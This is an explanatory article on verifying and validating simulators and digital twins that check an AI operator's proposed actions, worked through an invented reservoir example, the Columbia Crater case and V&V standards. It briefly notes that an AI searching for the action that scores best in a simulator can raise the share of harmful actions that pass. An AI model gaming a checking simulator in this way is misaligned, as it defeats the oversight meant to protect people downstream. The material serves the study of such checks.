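# Validating simulators and digital twins used to check an AI's proposed actions

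## What a simulated result can say about a proposed action

A simulator is a program that computes how a real system would behave under given conditions and actions. Engineers, epidemiologists, weather forecasters and economists use simulators for trials that would be too slow, costly or dangerous on the real system. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system proposes an action in the world, the people responsible can likewise simulate it before anyone carries it out. How much they can conclude from the result about the real action depends on how they have checked the simulator, and for which question.

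A digital twin is a simulator of one particular system, such as a single jet engine, that its owners keep up to date with data from that system and use to make decisions about it. People have applied the term to anything from a simple virtual copy to a model with a live data feed. In 2023 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine proposed a stricter definition, which Sel, Hawkins-Daarud and colleagues (2025) adopt for medicine in *Survey and perspective on verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification of digital twins*. Under that definition, a twin is a set of "virtual information constructs" that mimics how a natural, engineered or social system is built and behaves. It must also take in new data from its physical counterpart, be able to predict, and inform "decisions that realize value". In *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling & Simulation in Digital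 Twins*, Zech and David (2026) reserve the term for systems that can also act on the physical object, and call a copy that only receives data a digital shadow.

Simulators get their rules from different sources, so they go wrong in different ways. An engineering twin combines the laws of physics with measurements from one machine or structure. An epidemic model moves people between groups such as susceptible, infected and recovered, at rates that depend on who meets whom. A learned weather model is a neural network trained on decades of records to predict how one state of the atmosphere follows another. An economic agent model simulates individual households, firms or banks, each with its own rule of behaviour, and adds up what they do.

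AI can enter this picture in three places. It can propose the action, it can be the simulator, or it can have written the simulator. Zech and David describe twins that work out a control strategy for the physical system and may apply it without a person in between, which is the proposing role. They also describe a port structure for which engineers first built a detailed physics model, too slow for real-time use, and then trained a neural network on its output. The network now does the predicting, so there the AI is the simulator. As for writing, Feldkamp, Giabbanelli and David (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, review work in which a large language model turns an expert's plain description of how people behave into the executable rules of an agent model. (They sort the field differently, along a line from AI as the modeller's assistant to AI as a replacement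 for the model or the modeller.)

These roles need different checks. A person can read AI-written code line by line, but faulty code may still give plausible numbers. A neural network has no readable rules to inspect, and Feldkamp and colleagues warn that its results can worsen quickly far from the training data. If one AI system both proposes an action and builds the simulator that tests it, the same misunderstanding can affect both, and then the test will not reveal it.

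### A reservoir before a storm

An invented example makes the vocabulary easier to hold on to. A reservoir stands at 97 m and the crest of its dam is at 100 m. Each metre of level corresponds to 10 million cubic metres of water. Forecasters expect a storm to bring in 40 million cubic metres, and an AI operator proposes to release 20 million before the rain arrives. Stripped to the bare water balance, the simulator computes

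$$\text{peak level} = 97 - \frac{20}{10} + \frac{40}{10} = 99 \text{ m},$$

one metre below the crest. Without the release the same sum gives 101 m, and water goes over the top of the dam. With the release but an inflow of 50 million, it gives exactly 100 m. A real simulator would also have to compute how rain on the hills becomes inflow and how fast the gates can pass water, and most of the doubt about the 99 would come from there.

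Verification means checking that the program correctly computes the intended model. If a programmer has entered the release in thousands of cubic metres where the equation expects millions, verification should catch the error without any measurements from the dam. Validation means checking how well the model agrees with the real system for a stated use. Here, that could mean comparing predicted and measured peaks in earlier storms. Calibration means adjusting parameters, such as the share of rain that the soil absorbs, until the output fits data. A good fit after calibration is weak evidence for the model because the modeller chose the parameters to produce that fit. In *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, Babuška and Oden (2006) hold that verification can be done with a high degree of confidence and that validation is the bottleneck.

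A simulator is validated for a context of use, which is the question, decision and conditions for which people want to rely on its result. For the reservoir, the question is whether the peak will stay under 100 m after a release of about this size, given forecasts as good as the operator normally gets. The validity domain is the range of conditions in which someone has compared the simulator with reality. If the largest storm in the records brought 25 million cubic metres, a storm of 40 million lies outside that domain, and the simulated peak of 99 m is an extrapolation, even if the simulator closely matches reality within the domain.

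### Whether a model can be validated at all

The best-known attack on the idea that models can be validated comes from the earth sciences. In the early 1990s, US agencies were using computer models to argue that a proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, would be safe. The Department of Energy defined validation as establishing that a model "reflects the behavior of the real world". Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argued in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences* that this is impossible, even in theory. By "verification" they mean demonstrating that a model is true, which takes much more than checking its code.

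Their argument starts from the difference between closed and open systems. One can prove a statement true only in a closed system, where every component is independently established and known to be correct. A piece of mathematics inside a program can meet that condition, but a groundwater model cannot, because it depends on the properties of rock where nobody has drilled, averaged over blocks that may be kilometres wide. The measurements themselves also rest on further assumptions.

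If a model disagrees with observation, something is wrong, but the modeller often can't tell which assumption is to blame. The modeller learns even less from agreement, because several different models can produce the same output, and two errors inside one model can cancel each other undetected. Inferring from a match that the model is true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. For example, suppose an author promises to stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. A visitor who finds her at her desk cannot conclude that it is raining.

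Oreskes and colleagues also criticize hydrologists' practice of tuning a model to one half of the data and then "verifying" it on the other half. The model usually fits the second half poorly, so the modeller tunes it again, and the second half becomes part of the calibration. They call the result "forced empirical adequacy". They also cite a review of five groundwater models whose predictions researchers later compared with what had happened; none were accurate. They write that the same limits "no doubt" apply to many biological, economic and AI models.

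Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model can be confirmed to a degree. The more observations a model matches, and the more varied they are, the more likely it is that its basic conception is sound. The modeller has to show how far the model corresponds to the world and where the correspondence stops. Rykiel (1996) found validation described in the ecological literature of the time as both essential and impossible, and much of that disagreement is over what the word means. Here, validation means comparing a model with measurements for a stated use, which Oreskes and colleagues recommend under another name.

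The philosopher Wendy Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, accepts that nobody can prove a model true, but disagrees with them about trying to confirm one. She thinks this is the wrong aim because modellers usually know that some of their assumptions are false, having simplified on purpose. Calling a model confirmed also encourages users to trust outputs that nobody has tested. She argues that modellers should instead test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

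She defines a model as adequate for purpose $P$ in a context of use $C$ if, whenever people use it in that type of context, they are very likely to achieve $P$. The context includes the users, their method and the circumstances. For example, the purpose of a storm-surge model at the US National Hurricane Center might be to predict whether the sea will exceed a hazardous level at certain places on the coast within 48 hours. The context would be the Center's forecasters following their usual procedure, with the power on and the climate much like today's. How likely success must be to count as "very likely" depends on what is at stake.

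Whether the reservoir simulator is good enough depends on the release being checked. If its predicted peaks are wrong by up to 30 cm, it is adequate for clearing a release with a predicted peak of 99 m, but not one with a predicted peak of 99.8 m. Judging its adequacy requires finding out how large its errors are in similar storms and releases, not settling whether its equations are true. Climate scientists already work this way, according to *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022). They gave some models of a recent generation less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but kept them for estimating certain other variables.

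Parker's view does not refute the 1994 argument by Oreskes and colleagues. "Very likely to succeed in cases of this type" is still an inference from past cases to new ones, and it is only as good as the judgement that the new case is of the same type. Oreskes and colleagues also anticipated a version of Parker's idea. They asked who has shown that a regulation is adequate, if a model need only be adequate for showing compliance with it. Parker can only answer that people must first state the purpose and what would count as success, which opens their choice to criticism but does not make it for them. Drawing on a study of microbiome data, Wallis (2026) argues in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool of evaluation when one group produces the data and another uses them. Her objection is about data models, but it plausibly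 also applies to simulators used by people who did not build them. Even so, Parker's version seems the better guide for a decision about one action, because evidence can count against it.

### What a pass is worth

A simulator that checks proposals is meant to separate harmful actions from safe ones. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 proposals, 900 safe and 100 harmful, and the simulator sorts them as follows.

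| | Simulator passes | Simulator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe proposals | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Harmful proposals | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| All proposals | 911 | 89 | 1,000 |

The false-pass rate is the share of harmful actions that the simulator shows as acceptable, here 20 of 100, or 20%. The person about to open the gates needs to know the share of passed proposals that are harmful, which is 20 of 911, or 2.2%. The risk was 10% before the run, so the pass lowered it by a factor of between four and five.

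Bayes' rule shows where the reduction comes from. The odds that a passed proposal is harmful are the odds beforehand, multiplied by the rate at which harmful proposals pass and divided by the rate at which safe ones do:

$$\frac{100}{900} \times \frac{0.20}{0.99} \approx 0.022.$$

If harmful and safe proposals passed the simulator at the same rate, a pass would not change the probability that a proposal is harmful, even if the simulator matched the real system closely in every other respect.

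Halving the simulator's false-pass rate would make its passes more reliable than eliminating its errors on safe proposals would. If it passed all 900 safe proposals, 20 of the 920 proposals it passed would be harmful, which is still 2.2%. If its false-pass rate were halved instead, the share would drop to 10 of 901, or 1.1%. A simulator with higher overall accuracy can also have less reliable passes. The simulator in the table gives the right verdict on 971 of 1,000 proposals. A rival that passes all 900 safe proposals and 28 of the harmful ones is right on 972, but 3.0% of the proposals it passes are harmful.

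Most validation data come from ordinary operation, where hardly anything goes wrong. A dam that has never overflowed provides many records of safe peaks but no harmful cases from which to count false passes. A simulator of that dam can therefore match forty years of lake levels very closely and still leave us with almost no information about how often it would pass a harmful action.

The 2.2% also depends on how often the AI proposes harmful actions. If half of 1,000 proposals were harmful, the same simulator would pass 595, of which 100, or about 17%, would be harmful. The share of harmful proposals that pass, 20% here, is also specific to these proposals and can rise when an AI searches for the action that scores best in the simulator.

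### Columbia and the Crater tool

On 16 January 2003, a block of insulating foam broke off the external tank of the space shuttle *Columbia* during launch and struck the left wing. Analysts noticed the strike on film only after the shuttle was in orbit. Engineers then had to assess the planned return to Earth. They asked for images of the wing, but managers declined to obtain them, so the assessment relied on calculation.

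For the heat-resistant tiles, Boeing's analysts used a tool called Crater. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) prints its single equation, which goes back to Apollo-era work on micrometeoroids:

$$p = \frac{0.0195\,(L/d)^{0.45}\; d\; \rho_P^{0.27}\,(V-V^*)^{2/3}}{S_T^{1/4}\,\rho_T^{1/6}}$$

Here $p$ is the depth of the damage; $L$, $d$ and $\rho_P$ are the length, diameter and density of the projectile; $V$ is the component of its velocity that drives it into the tile and $V^*$ the velocity needed to break the tile's coating; $S_T$ and $\rho_T$ are the tile's strength and density. Engineers had compared Crater only with impact tests that fired small projectiles at single tiles. Nobody had tested larger pieces, because nobody believed one could hit the shuttle.

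| Quantity | Range tested or validated | Analysis for *Columbia* |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter $d$ | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Ratio $L/d$ | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Foam density | 1 to 3 lb per cubic foot | 2.4 lb per cubic foot |
| Velocity | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

Three of the five rows look fine, but the foam was 400 times larger than anything in the tests (the team thought 640 times). The equation multiplies by $d$, so it gives three times the depth for a projectile of the same shape and three times the width. It gives a result even for a piece as large as the foam, although no test had shown that tiles behave that way at such a size.

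Crater predicted damage deeper than the tile was thick, but the engineers discounted the result. They regarded Crater as "conservative" because it had predicted more damage than occurred in tests on small pieces, and they knew that the equation left out the tile's denser, stronger bottom layer. Both reasons were plausible, but the tendency to overpredict was itself a finding from the small tests. The Board concluded that Crater's precision is unknown outside its validated limits, so there it could underpredict damage as well as overpredict it.

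The analysts had even less evidence about the reinforced carbon panels on the wing's leading edge. *Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact*, the Boeing slides of 23 January by Parker (a different Parker), Chao and colleagues (2003), states that no test data existed for foam hitting these panels. The team instead used a similar algorithm that engineers had calibrated with ice in 1984. It indicated that a strike at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. In one of the team's impact scenarios, the foam hit a panel at 21 degrees. The analysts judged, without further calculation, that this would also be safe because foam is less dense than ice.

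Taken at face value, both calculations were warnings, but in both cases people treated the warning as a pass. A list of the program's errors would miss this failure, which supports Parker's point that adequacy belongs to a tool together with its users, method and circumstances. Crater may well have been adequate for its normal job of judging small ice debris around launch. Here it was used for the first time on a mission already in orbit, by an engineer who had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it now. Some of the uncertainty was then lost as the result was reported to senior managers. On 24 January the team stressed to the manager it briefed how far outside the database the foam lay. An hour later he gave the mission's management team an oral summary without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty" about the debris, but reported no sign of a burn-through and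 no safety-of-flight issue. The Board notes that nobody asked a technical question.

*Columbia* broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing its seven astronauts. That July, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal, investigators fired a 0.76 kg piece of foam at a leading-edge panel at 237 metres per second, and it punched a 400 mm by 400 mm hole.

Boeing said in Nextgov's *Columbia board blasts use of analysis tool* (2003) that Crater had not been designed for this, but that it was the only tool the team had and there was no time to build another. That explains why the team ran Crater, but it does not make the output evidence that re-entry was safe. A result so far outside the tests was better used as a reason to get the photographs the engineers were asking for. More detailed impact codes existed, but Boeing and NASA had not approved them, because matching them to test results takes time. *Test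 and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing* describes how engineers did this after the accident with one such code, LS-DYNA. They compared it with a full-scale foam test on a wing panel and used it for prediction only after the two agreed. NASA later wrote a standard for models and simulations.

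## Verification and validation: checking the code and comparing it with measurements

In the reservoir simulator, a coding mistake that makes every peak 0.4 m too high could hide a gap in the hydrology that makes every peak 0.4 m too low. Engineers verify a program before they compare it with measurements so that such errors don't cancel unnoticed. According to *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020), this order has been a fixed principle since the first standard on the subject.

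Verification has two parts. Code verification checks the program for mistakes. Solution verification estimates how far a particular run is from the exact solution of its equations, since even a correct program must divide space and time into steps of finite size.

### Tests with known answers

The easiest tests are cases that someone can work out by hand. With no rain and closed gates, the lake has to stay at 97 m. If the operator releases 10 million cubic metres in dry weather, the lake has to fall by exactly 1 m, and a program that reads the release in the wrong unit will fail this test. But such simple cases leave much of the program unused, such as the part that computes how the flow through a gate depends on the level behind it.

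The method of manufactured solutions gets around this by starting from the answer. Suppose the program solves

$$10\,\frac{dh}{dt} = I(t) - Q(h),$$

where $h$ is the level in metres, $t$ the time in days, $I$ the inflow and $Q(h)$ the outflow through the gates, both in millions of cubic metres per day. For a realistic $Q$ there is usually no formula for the solution. So the tester simply decides that the level shall be $h^*(t) = 97 + \sin t$ and works out which inflow would produce it:

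$$I^*(t) = 10\cos t + Q(97 + \sin t).$$

The tester then feeds this inflow to the program and compares the output with $97 + \sin t$. No real weather would produce this inflow, which can even be negative, but the test checks only the program's arithmetic. The tester has to compute $Q$ separately, because using the program's own routine would hide any mistake in it.

Fluid simulators have no convenient inflow to adjust, so testers add the leftover terms to the equations as an artificial source. *A global mass-preserving numerical method for low-Mach-number real-gas flows in closed systems* (2026) describes the procedure for a gas simulator. The simulator's developers chose fields that satisfy the boundary conditions, substituted them into the equations, added the leftover terms to the solver and repeated the run on finer and finer grids. They wanted to test the coupling between pressure and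 gas motion, which problems solved by hand seldom test.

The tester needs the finer grids because the output never matches the manufactured solution exactly. The error of a method of order $p$ shrinks roughly as $C\Delta^p$, where $\Delta$ is the step size and $C$ a constant, so halving the step divides the error by about $2^p$. The tester checks whether the program achieves the $p$ that theory predicts. *Development of Anisotropic Magnetized Viscosity for Magnetized Liner Inertial Fusion Simulations* (2026) applies this standard to a fusion code that is second-order in space and first-order in time, so its errors have to shrink at those two rates. This test is much stricter than checking whether the errors are small, since a program with a subtle mistake can be quite accurate on a coarse grid and then stop improving on finer ones.

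The tester has to know which order of accuracy to expect. *FrFNO* (2026) verifies a conventional solver used as the reference for a neural network. The solver's observed order in space was 2.000 with diffusion alone, but dropped towards 1 when it also computed how the flow carries material, because it used a first-order method for that part. A tester who expected 2 throughout would have mistaken the drop for a bug.

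A badly chosen manufactured solution can also make a correct program fail the test. Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, tested a solver for a swirling fluid in a disk. The solver sets the fluid's local rotation to zero outside the disk, but an early manufactured solution did not fade to zero at the rim. The errors grew as the grid got finer, with an observed order of −0.06. With a solution that flattened out at the rim, the same solver had an observed order of 1.99. Musah had to run this test at 50 times the viscosity of the actual problem because the solver's iteration did not converge at the lower value. The test therefore verifies the discretisation, but not the program at the viscosity of the actual problem.

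### Conserved quantities and metamorphic tests

Some checks test whether quantities balance, so they don't need a known solution for comparison. In a reservoir model, inflow minus outflow over any run must equal the change in storage. In an epidemic model without births, deaths or travel, the groups must add up to the same number of people every day. In a closed economic model, every payment someone makes must go to someone else. A few lines of code can test such a balance after every run, including runs for conditions nobody has observed.

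Musah's main experiment, on neural networks trained to satisfy physical equations, shows what can happen without such checks. Developers usually judge these networks by the residual, the amount by which the output fails to satisfy the equations. Musah trained 64 matched pairs on two problems. One network in each pair had an identity that defines the problem built into its structure, while the other only received a small penalty during training for violating it. In 53 of the 64 pairs (83%), the network with the penalty had the lower residual although it failed the checks and its partner passed them, so a developer choosing by residual would have picked the wrong one. Checking an integral that must be zero for any genuine flow identified the faulty network in 38 of the 64 pairs and never rejected a sound one. This is a single-author preprint on small problems, and the rate differed between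 them (23 of 32 pairs and 30 of 32), so the 83% is not a general figure. But the mechanism is plausible, because a network that can violate one equation may be able to satisfy another more closely as a result.

One faulty network passed all of these checks. Musah had given it a built-in bias toward four vortices at fixed places, and it produced four vortices. When Musah removed the force that drives the flow and trained the network again, a measure of the total rotation fell only from 0.601 to 0.569, so about 95% of the apparent flow did not come from the physics.

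The check that exposed this network is close to what software engineers call a metamorphic test. The tester changes an input and checks that the output changes as it should, without knowing the right output for either run. For the reservoir, releasing an extra 1 million cubic metres before the storm must lower the peak by 0.1 m, as long as the gates behave the same way afterwards. Delaying both the whole storm and the release by a day must delay the peak by a day without changing its height. In an epidemic model, splitting a town into two identical halves that mix freely must not change the total number of infections.

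Metamorphic tests are useful for large simulators, and for code written by an AI, because the right answer is rarely available. Some are much stronger than others. If the program mistakenly divides every release by a thousand, a larger release still lowers the peak, so a test that checks only the direction of the change passes. A test that checks the amount fails, because the peak drops by 0.0001 m instead of 0.1 m. The relation being tested must also be true of the model. For example, a larger release lowers the peak in the lake but not in the river below the dam.

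### Refining the grid

When the real storm has no known solution, engineers can still estimate the numerical error by repeating the run on finer grids. Suppose the simulator divides the hills and the lake into cells, and halving the cell size twice gives peaks of 98.00, 98.16 and 98.20 m. The changes are 0.16 m and then 0.04 m, a ratio of 4. The observed order is

$$p = \frac{\ln(0.16/0.04)}{\ln 2} = 2.$$

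If the error keeps falling by a factor of 4 with every halving, the remaining changes add up to a third of the last one. Richardson extrapolation uses this to estimate the peak for infinitely small cells:

$$98.20 + \frac{98.20 - 98.16}{2^2 - 1} \approx 98.213 \text{ m}.$$

The finest run therefore gives a lake level about 0.013 m below the exact solution of its equations. Engineers often report this error as a grid convergence index, which is the estimated error multiplied by a safety factor. The NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on NASA's website, recommends a factor of 1.25 for three or more grids and 3 for only two. Here 1.25 gives a band of about 0.017 m. The index is normally a percentage of the computed value, but that makes no sense for a lake level because the percentage would depend on where the surveyors put zero.

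The tutorial's example is the pressure recovery of an engine inlet, calculated as 0.96178, 0.96854 and 0.97050 on successively finer grids. The observed order is 1.79 rather than the theoretical 2, which the tutorial attributes to factors such as stretched grid cells and shock waves. Richardson extrapolation gives 0.97130. To check whether the grids are fine enough for the extrapolation to hold, the tutorial compares the index for the two finer grids with that for the two coarser ones and gets a ratio of 1.002, where 1 is ideal. But this check can hardly fail, because when the order comes from the same three grids, the ratio is always the finest result divided by the next finest, here 0.97050/0.96854. A fourth grid would properly test whether the first three were fine enough. For the reservoir, it should give 98.21 m, and a result of 98.25 m would mean that the first three grids were too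 coarse for the extrapolation.

Refinement also assumes that the equations stay the same while the grid changes. In some turbulence simulations the equations change with the grid, because the cell size determines which eddies the model computes and which it approximates. *Verification and Validation* (2021) proposes a strategy that removes this dependence, so that engineers can separate numerical error from modelling error.

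A converged value can still be wrong. *FrFNO* notes that mesh refinement alone "only establishes self-convergence". If the programmer had entered the release in the wrong unit, the three peaks would be wrong but would probably still converge at order 2. *FrFNO* therefore combines refinement with manufactured solutions and a second, independently coded solver that converges to the same limit.

### Comparing a simulated peak with a measured one

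The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published its standard for validation, V&V 20 (*Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer*), in 2009 and reaffirmed it in 2021. The standard grew out of a US Navy research programme of the late 1990s, which tested ship models in three towing tanks to find out whether designers could rely on new flow codes for the next generation of ships. Hugh Coleman, who had developed the approach with Fred Stern, later chaired the ASME committee.

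The method compares a simulated value $S$ with a measured value $D$ for the same event. Coleman, in *An Overview of ASME V&V 20*, writes the difference as

$$E = S - D = \delta_{\text{model}} + (\delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_D).$$

The engineer wants $\delta_{\text{model}}$, the error that comes from the model's assumptions. The terms in brackets are the errors from imperfect inputs, from the numerical solution and from the measurement. Nobody knows their values, but engineers can estimate how large each is likely to be, as a standard uncertainty $u$. If the three are independent, they combine to

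$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2},$$

and the model error probably lies in the interval $E \pm u_{\text{val}}$.

Take a past storm in which the lake rose from 96.4 m to a measured peak of $D = 98.6$ m, while the simulator gives $S = 98.2$ m. The grid study supports a numerical uncertainty of 0.02 m. The inputs recorded for the storm leave the inflow uncertain by 2 million cubic metres, and since 10 million make a metre, $u_{\text{input}}$ is 0.2 m. Waves and the position of the gauge make the measured peak uncertain by 0.1 m. Then

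$$E = 98.2 - 98.6 = -0.4 \text{ m}, \qquad u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.22 \text{ m}.$$

The model probably put the peak between 0.18 and 0.62 m too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval is about twice as wide and runs from −0.85 to +0.05 m. The data from this storm therefore do not quite rule out an unbiased model, though 0.4 m too low remains the best estimate. The inputs contribute 79% of $u_{\text{val}}^2$ and the grid less than 1%, so another month spent refining the grid would barely reduce the uncertainty, but better rain gauges in the hills might show whether the model is biased.

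When $E$ is smaller than $u_{\text{val}}$, the reason may be poor measurements rather than an accurate model. If the gauge could be wrong by a metre, the same error of 0.4 m would fall well within the uncertainty, but the model would be no better. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) warns that poor experimental data provide almost no useful information about a model's validity. Eça, Dowding and Roache (2022), in *On the Interpretation and Scope of the V&V 20 Standard*, stress that the procedure estimates the model error and is not a pass/fail test. Whether an error of 0.4 m is acceptable depends on the decision the model informs.

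### Carrying the error over to a new release

Now suppose the AI operator proposes to release only 15 million cubic metres before the coming storm, perhaps to save water for the summer. The simulator predicts a peak of 99.5 m, half a metre below the crest. If this prediction is again 0.4 m too low, the best estimate is 99.9 m. The standard uncertainty of 0.22 m gives a range of about 99.7 to 100.1 m, which includes the level of the crest. Under a normal distribution, the chance of water going over the dam is about one in three.

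Even that is probably too optimistic, because the 0.22 m covers only uncertainty about the old error, not about the new storm. Romero (2020), in *Relationships between ASME VV 10 & 20, AIAA CFD, and Real Space*, distinguishes uncertainties that remain whenever the model is used, such as doubt about a parameter used in every run, from those that belong only to the validation test, such as doubt about how much rain fell that day. If the 0.2 m of input uncertainty came from the old storm's rainfall, and the new forecast is just as uncertain, the engineer has to include another 0.2 m for the new storm. The combined uncertainty is then about 0.30 m, and the range widens to between 99.6 and 100.2 m.

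The assumption that most needs defending is that an error of 0.4 m in one storm will also be 0.4 m in another. The simulator may instead compute too little runoff from any given rain, so that the error grows with the size of the storm. In the old storm the lake rose 2.2 m, but the simulator gave 1.8 m, so the measured rise was 1.22 times the simulated one. Multiplying the 4 m rise simulated for the coming storm by the same factor gives a peak of 100.4 m instead of 99.9 m. The one measured storm fits both assumptions equally well, so choosing between them requires either measurements from storms of different sizes or an understanding of why the simulator's result was too low.

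In the terms of ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), the prediction is extrapolative because the coming storm lies outside the validity domain. V&V 20 does not help with this. Coleman limits the standard's scope to the validation point, meaning the conditions of the measured event, and Romero notes that the standard has no established method for correcting a bias or extrapolating it to new predictions.

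### Comparing a whole set of storms

A single error says little about a simulator that people will use for many different storms. If the peaks vary from storm to storm, one can compare the simulated distribution with the measured one. ASME's standard for solid mechanics, V&V 10, uses the area metric for this. Let $F_S(x)$ be the share of simulated peaks that do not exceed $x$, and $F_D(x)$ the same for the measured peaks. The metric is the area between the two curves:

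$$d = \int |F_S(x) - F_D(x)|\,dx.$$

It has the same unit as the quantity itself, here metres. For two samples of the same size, it is easy to compute by hand by sorting both and averaging the gaps between values of the same rank.

| | Lowest peak | Second | Third | Highest peak | Area metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 98.0 m | 98.2 m | 98.4 m | 99.0 m | |
| Simulator A | 97.8 m | 98.0 m | 98.2 m | 98.4 m | 0.3 m |
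| Simulator B | 97.7 m | 97.9 m | 98.1 m | 98.7 m | 0.3 m |

Both simulators score 0.3 m, but A misses the highest peak by 0.6 m, while B misses every peak by the same 0.3 m. B is clearly better for the safety of the dam, and its error would be easier to correct. Romero makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that many different mismatches produce the same score and that it is hard to say what a given score means for a decision. Romero prefers to compare chosen percentiles, particularly for safety margins, where only one end of the distribution matters.

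Another weakness is that sorting discards which storm produced each peak. A simulator that gave the right four peaks but assigned them to the wrong storms would get a perfect score of zero. The area metric therefore suits questions about how often the lake reaches a given level. For questions about whether it will reach that level next Tuesday, one needs the error for each storm.

Small samples make any comparison of distributions unreliable, and eight well-measured floods would be a good record for most dams. In Romero's example, an analyst fits a normal curve to eight values drawn from a normal distribution and reports the curve's central 95% range. That range contains the true central 95% only about 26% of the time.

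### When the parameters absorb the model's error

The modeller could remove the 0.4 m error by calibration, lowering the share of rain that the soil absorbs until the simulated peak is 98.6 m and $E$ is zero. The comparison would then no longer test the model, because the modeller chose the parameter to produce the match. The formula for $u_{\text{val}}$ would also no longer apply, because it assumes that $S$ and $D$ have no errors in common, and calibration carries any error in the gauge reading into the simulated peak.

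With many data points the effect is less extreme but can still be large. Suppose someone fits a linear model with $k$ adjustable parameters to $n$ measurements with noise variance $\sigma^2$. Even if the model has the right form, its average squared error is $\sigma^2(1 - k/n)$ on the fitted data and $\sigma^2(1 + k/n)$ on new measurements under the same conditions. With ten storms and five parameters, the average squared error is three times as large on new storms as on the old ones. Retuning the model to the new storms would turn them into calibration data too, as Oreskes and colleagues warned.

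A well-planned validation also uses a different kind of measurement from the calibration, one closer to the model's intended use. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. Modellers would calibrate the model's friction to the speed of the ice surface, then validate the model against how fast the line where the ice begins to float has moved over the last decade, and only then predict the glacier's mass in 2100. Each step has less data than the one before and depends on more processes.

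Calibration can also do harm that a good fit conceals. Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan proposed a way of dealing with this in 2001. They describe measurements as the sum of the simulator, a discrepancy and noise:

$$y_i = S(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \varepsilon_i.$$

Here $x_i$ stands for the conditions, $\theta$ for the parameters and $\varepsilon_i$ for the measurement noise. The model discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is the difference between reality and the simulator that remains even with the best $\theta$. Its sign is opposite to that in V&V 20. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat the discrepancy as an unknown function of the conditions and estimate it together with the parameters.

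Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan showed in 2014 why leaving out the discrepancy term $\delta$ is dangerous. They used an imaginary machine that turns effort into work, and a simulator of it that ignores friction. Calibrating the simulator without $\delta$ gave a wrong value for the machine's efficiency with a narrow uncertainty range, and more data narrowed the range without correcting the value.

The same thing can happen at the reservoir. Suppose 60% of the rain runs off the hills, but ponds upstream hold back 4 million cubic metres in every storm. The simulator leaves out the ponds and computes the inflow as $\theta$ times the rain. In the records, storms of 20, 30 and 40 million cubic metres of rain brought inflows of 8, 14 and 20 million. The best fit is $\theta = 0.476$, which misses the three inflows by at most 1.5 million. With ten storms of each size and measurement noise of 1 million,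 the 95% range for $\theta$ is about 0.46 to 0.49, which looks precise but excludes the true value of 0.60. For a storm with 80 million cubic metres of rain, the calibrated simulator then gives an inflow of 38 million, but 44 million arrive, so the predicted peak is 0.6 m too low.

Adding a discrepancy term does not solve the problem by itself. The data fit equally well with $\theta = 0.60$ and a constant discrepancy of −4 million, or with $\theta = 0.476$ and a discrepancy that rises with the rain. A standard statistical choice is to model the discrepancy as a smooth function that fades to zero far from the data. For the large storm, the first combination would then give 48 million and the second 38 million, and both are wrong. Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan likewise found that a generic discrepancy term was not enough, and that the modeller has to add realistic knowledge about what the simulator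 leaves out. If hydrologists know that ponds hold back the same volume in every large storm, which statistics alone cannot establish, only $\theta = 0.60$ with a constant discrepancy of −4 million remains, and the prediction is correct.

### Choosing between actions

Often the AI operator must choose between several actions, and then the order of the peaks matters more than their exact heights. Suppose it considers two plans. In plan A, the operator releases 20 million cubic metres before the storm, and the simulated peak is 99.0 m. In plan B, the operator keeps the water and opens all the gates once the lake starts to rise, and the simulated peak is 98.8 m. If the simulator is 0.4 m too low for both, the real peaks are 99.4 m and 99.2 m, and B is still better by 0.2 m. But only plan B depends on how much water the gates can pass when fully open. If the simulator overestimates this flow,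 the real peak under B might be 99.7 m, making A the better plan.

In the notation of V&V 20, the real difference between the two peaks is

$$(S_B - S_A) - (\delta_B - \delta_A).$$

When comparing two plans, only the difference between their prediction errors matters. If each predicted peak has a standard error of 0.4 m and the two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference is $0.4\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} \approx 0.18$ m. If the errors are uncorrelated, it is 0.57 m, and a simulated advantage of 0.2 m is almost no evidence that one plan is better. A validation report that gives only the typical error of a single prediction omits the correlation, which someone comparing plans needs. The most useful measurements are of processes that only one plan depends on, in this case the flow through the open gates.

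The common error does not cancel when the question is whether any of the plans is safe, because each prediction is then compared with a fixed limit. If the simulator predicted water levels of 99.7 m for one plan and 99.9 m for the other, and both were 0.4 m too low, it would rank the plans correctly, but the water would go over the dam under either one.

In *SIRIS*, Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can judge when a simulator's error affects a choice. They used a simulator of the computer systems that run language models for many users, and changed one calculation, for example so that data transfers no longer competed for the same network connection. They then looked for pairs of workloads for which the altered simulator made inaccurate predictions and recommended the same design. The original simulator recommended that design for one workload and a different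 design for the other. A language model that always trusted or always distrusted the altered simulator could solve at most one problem in each pair.

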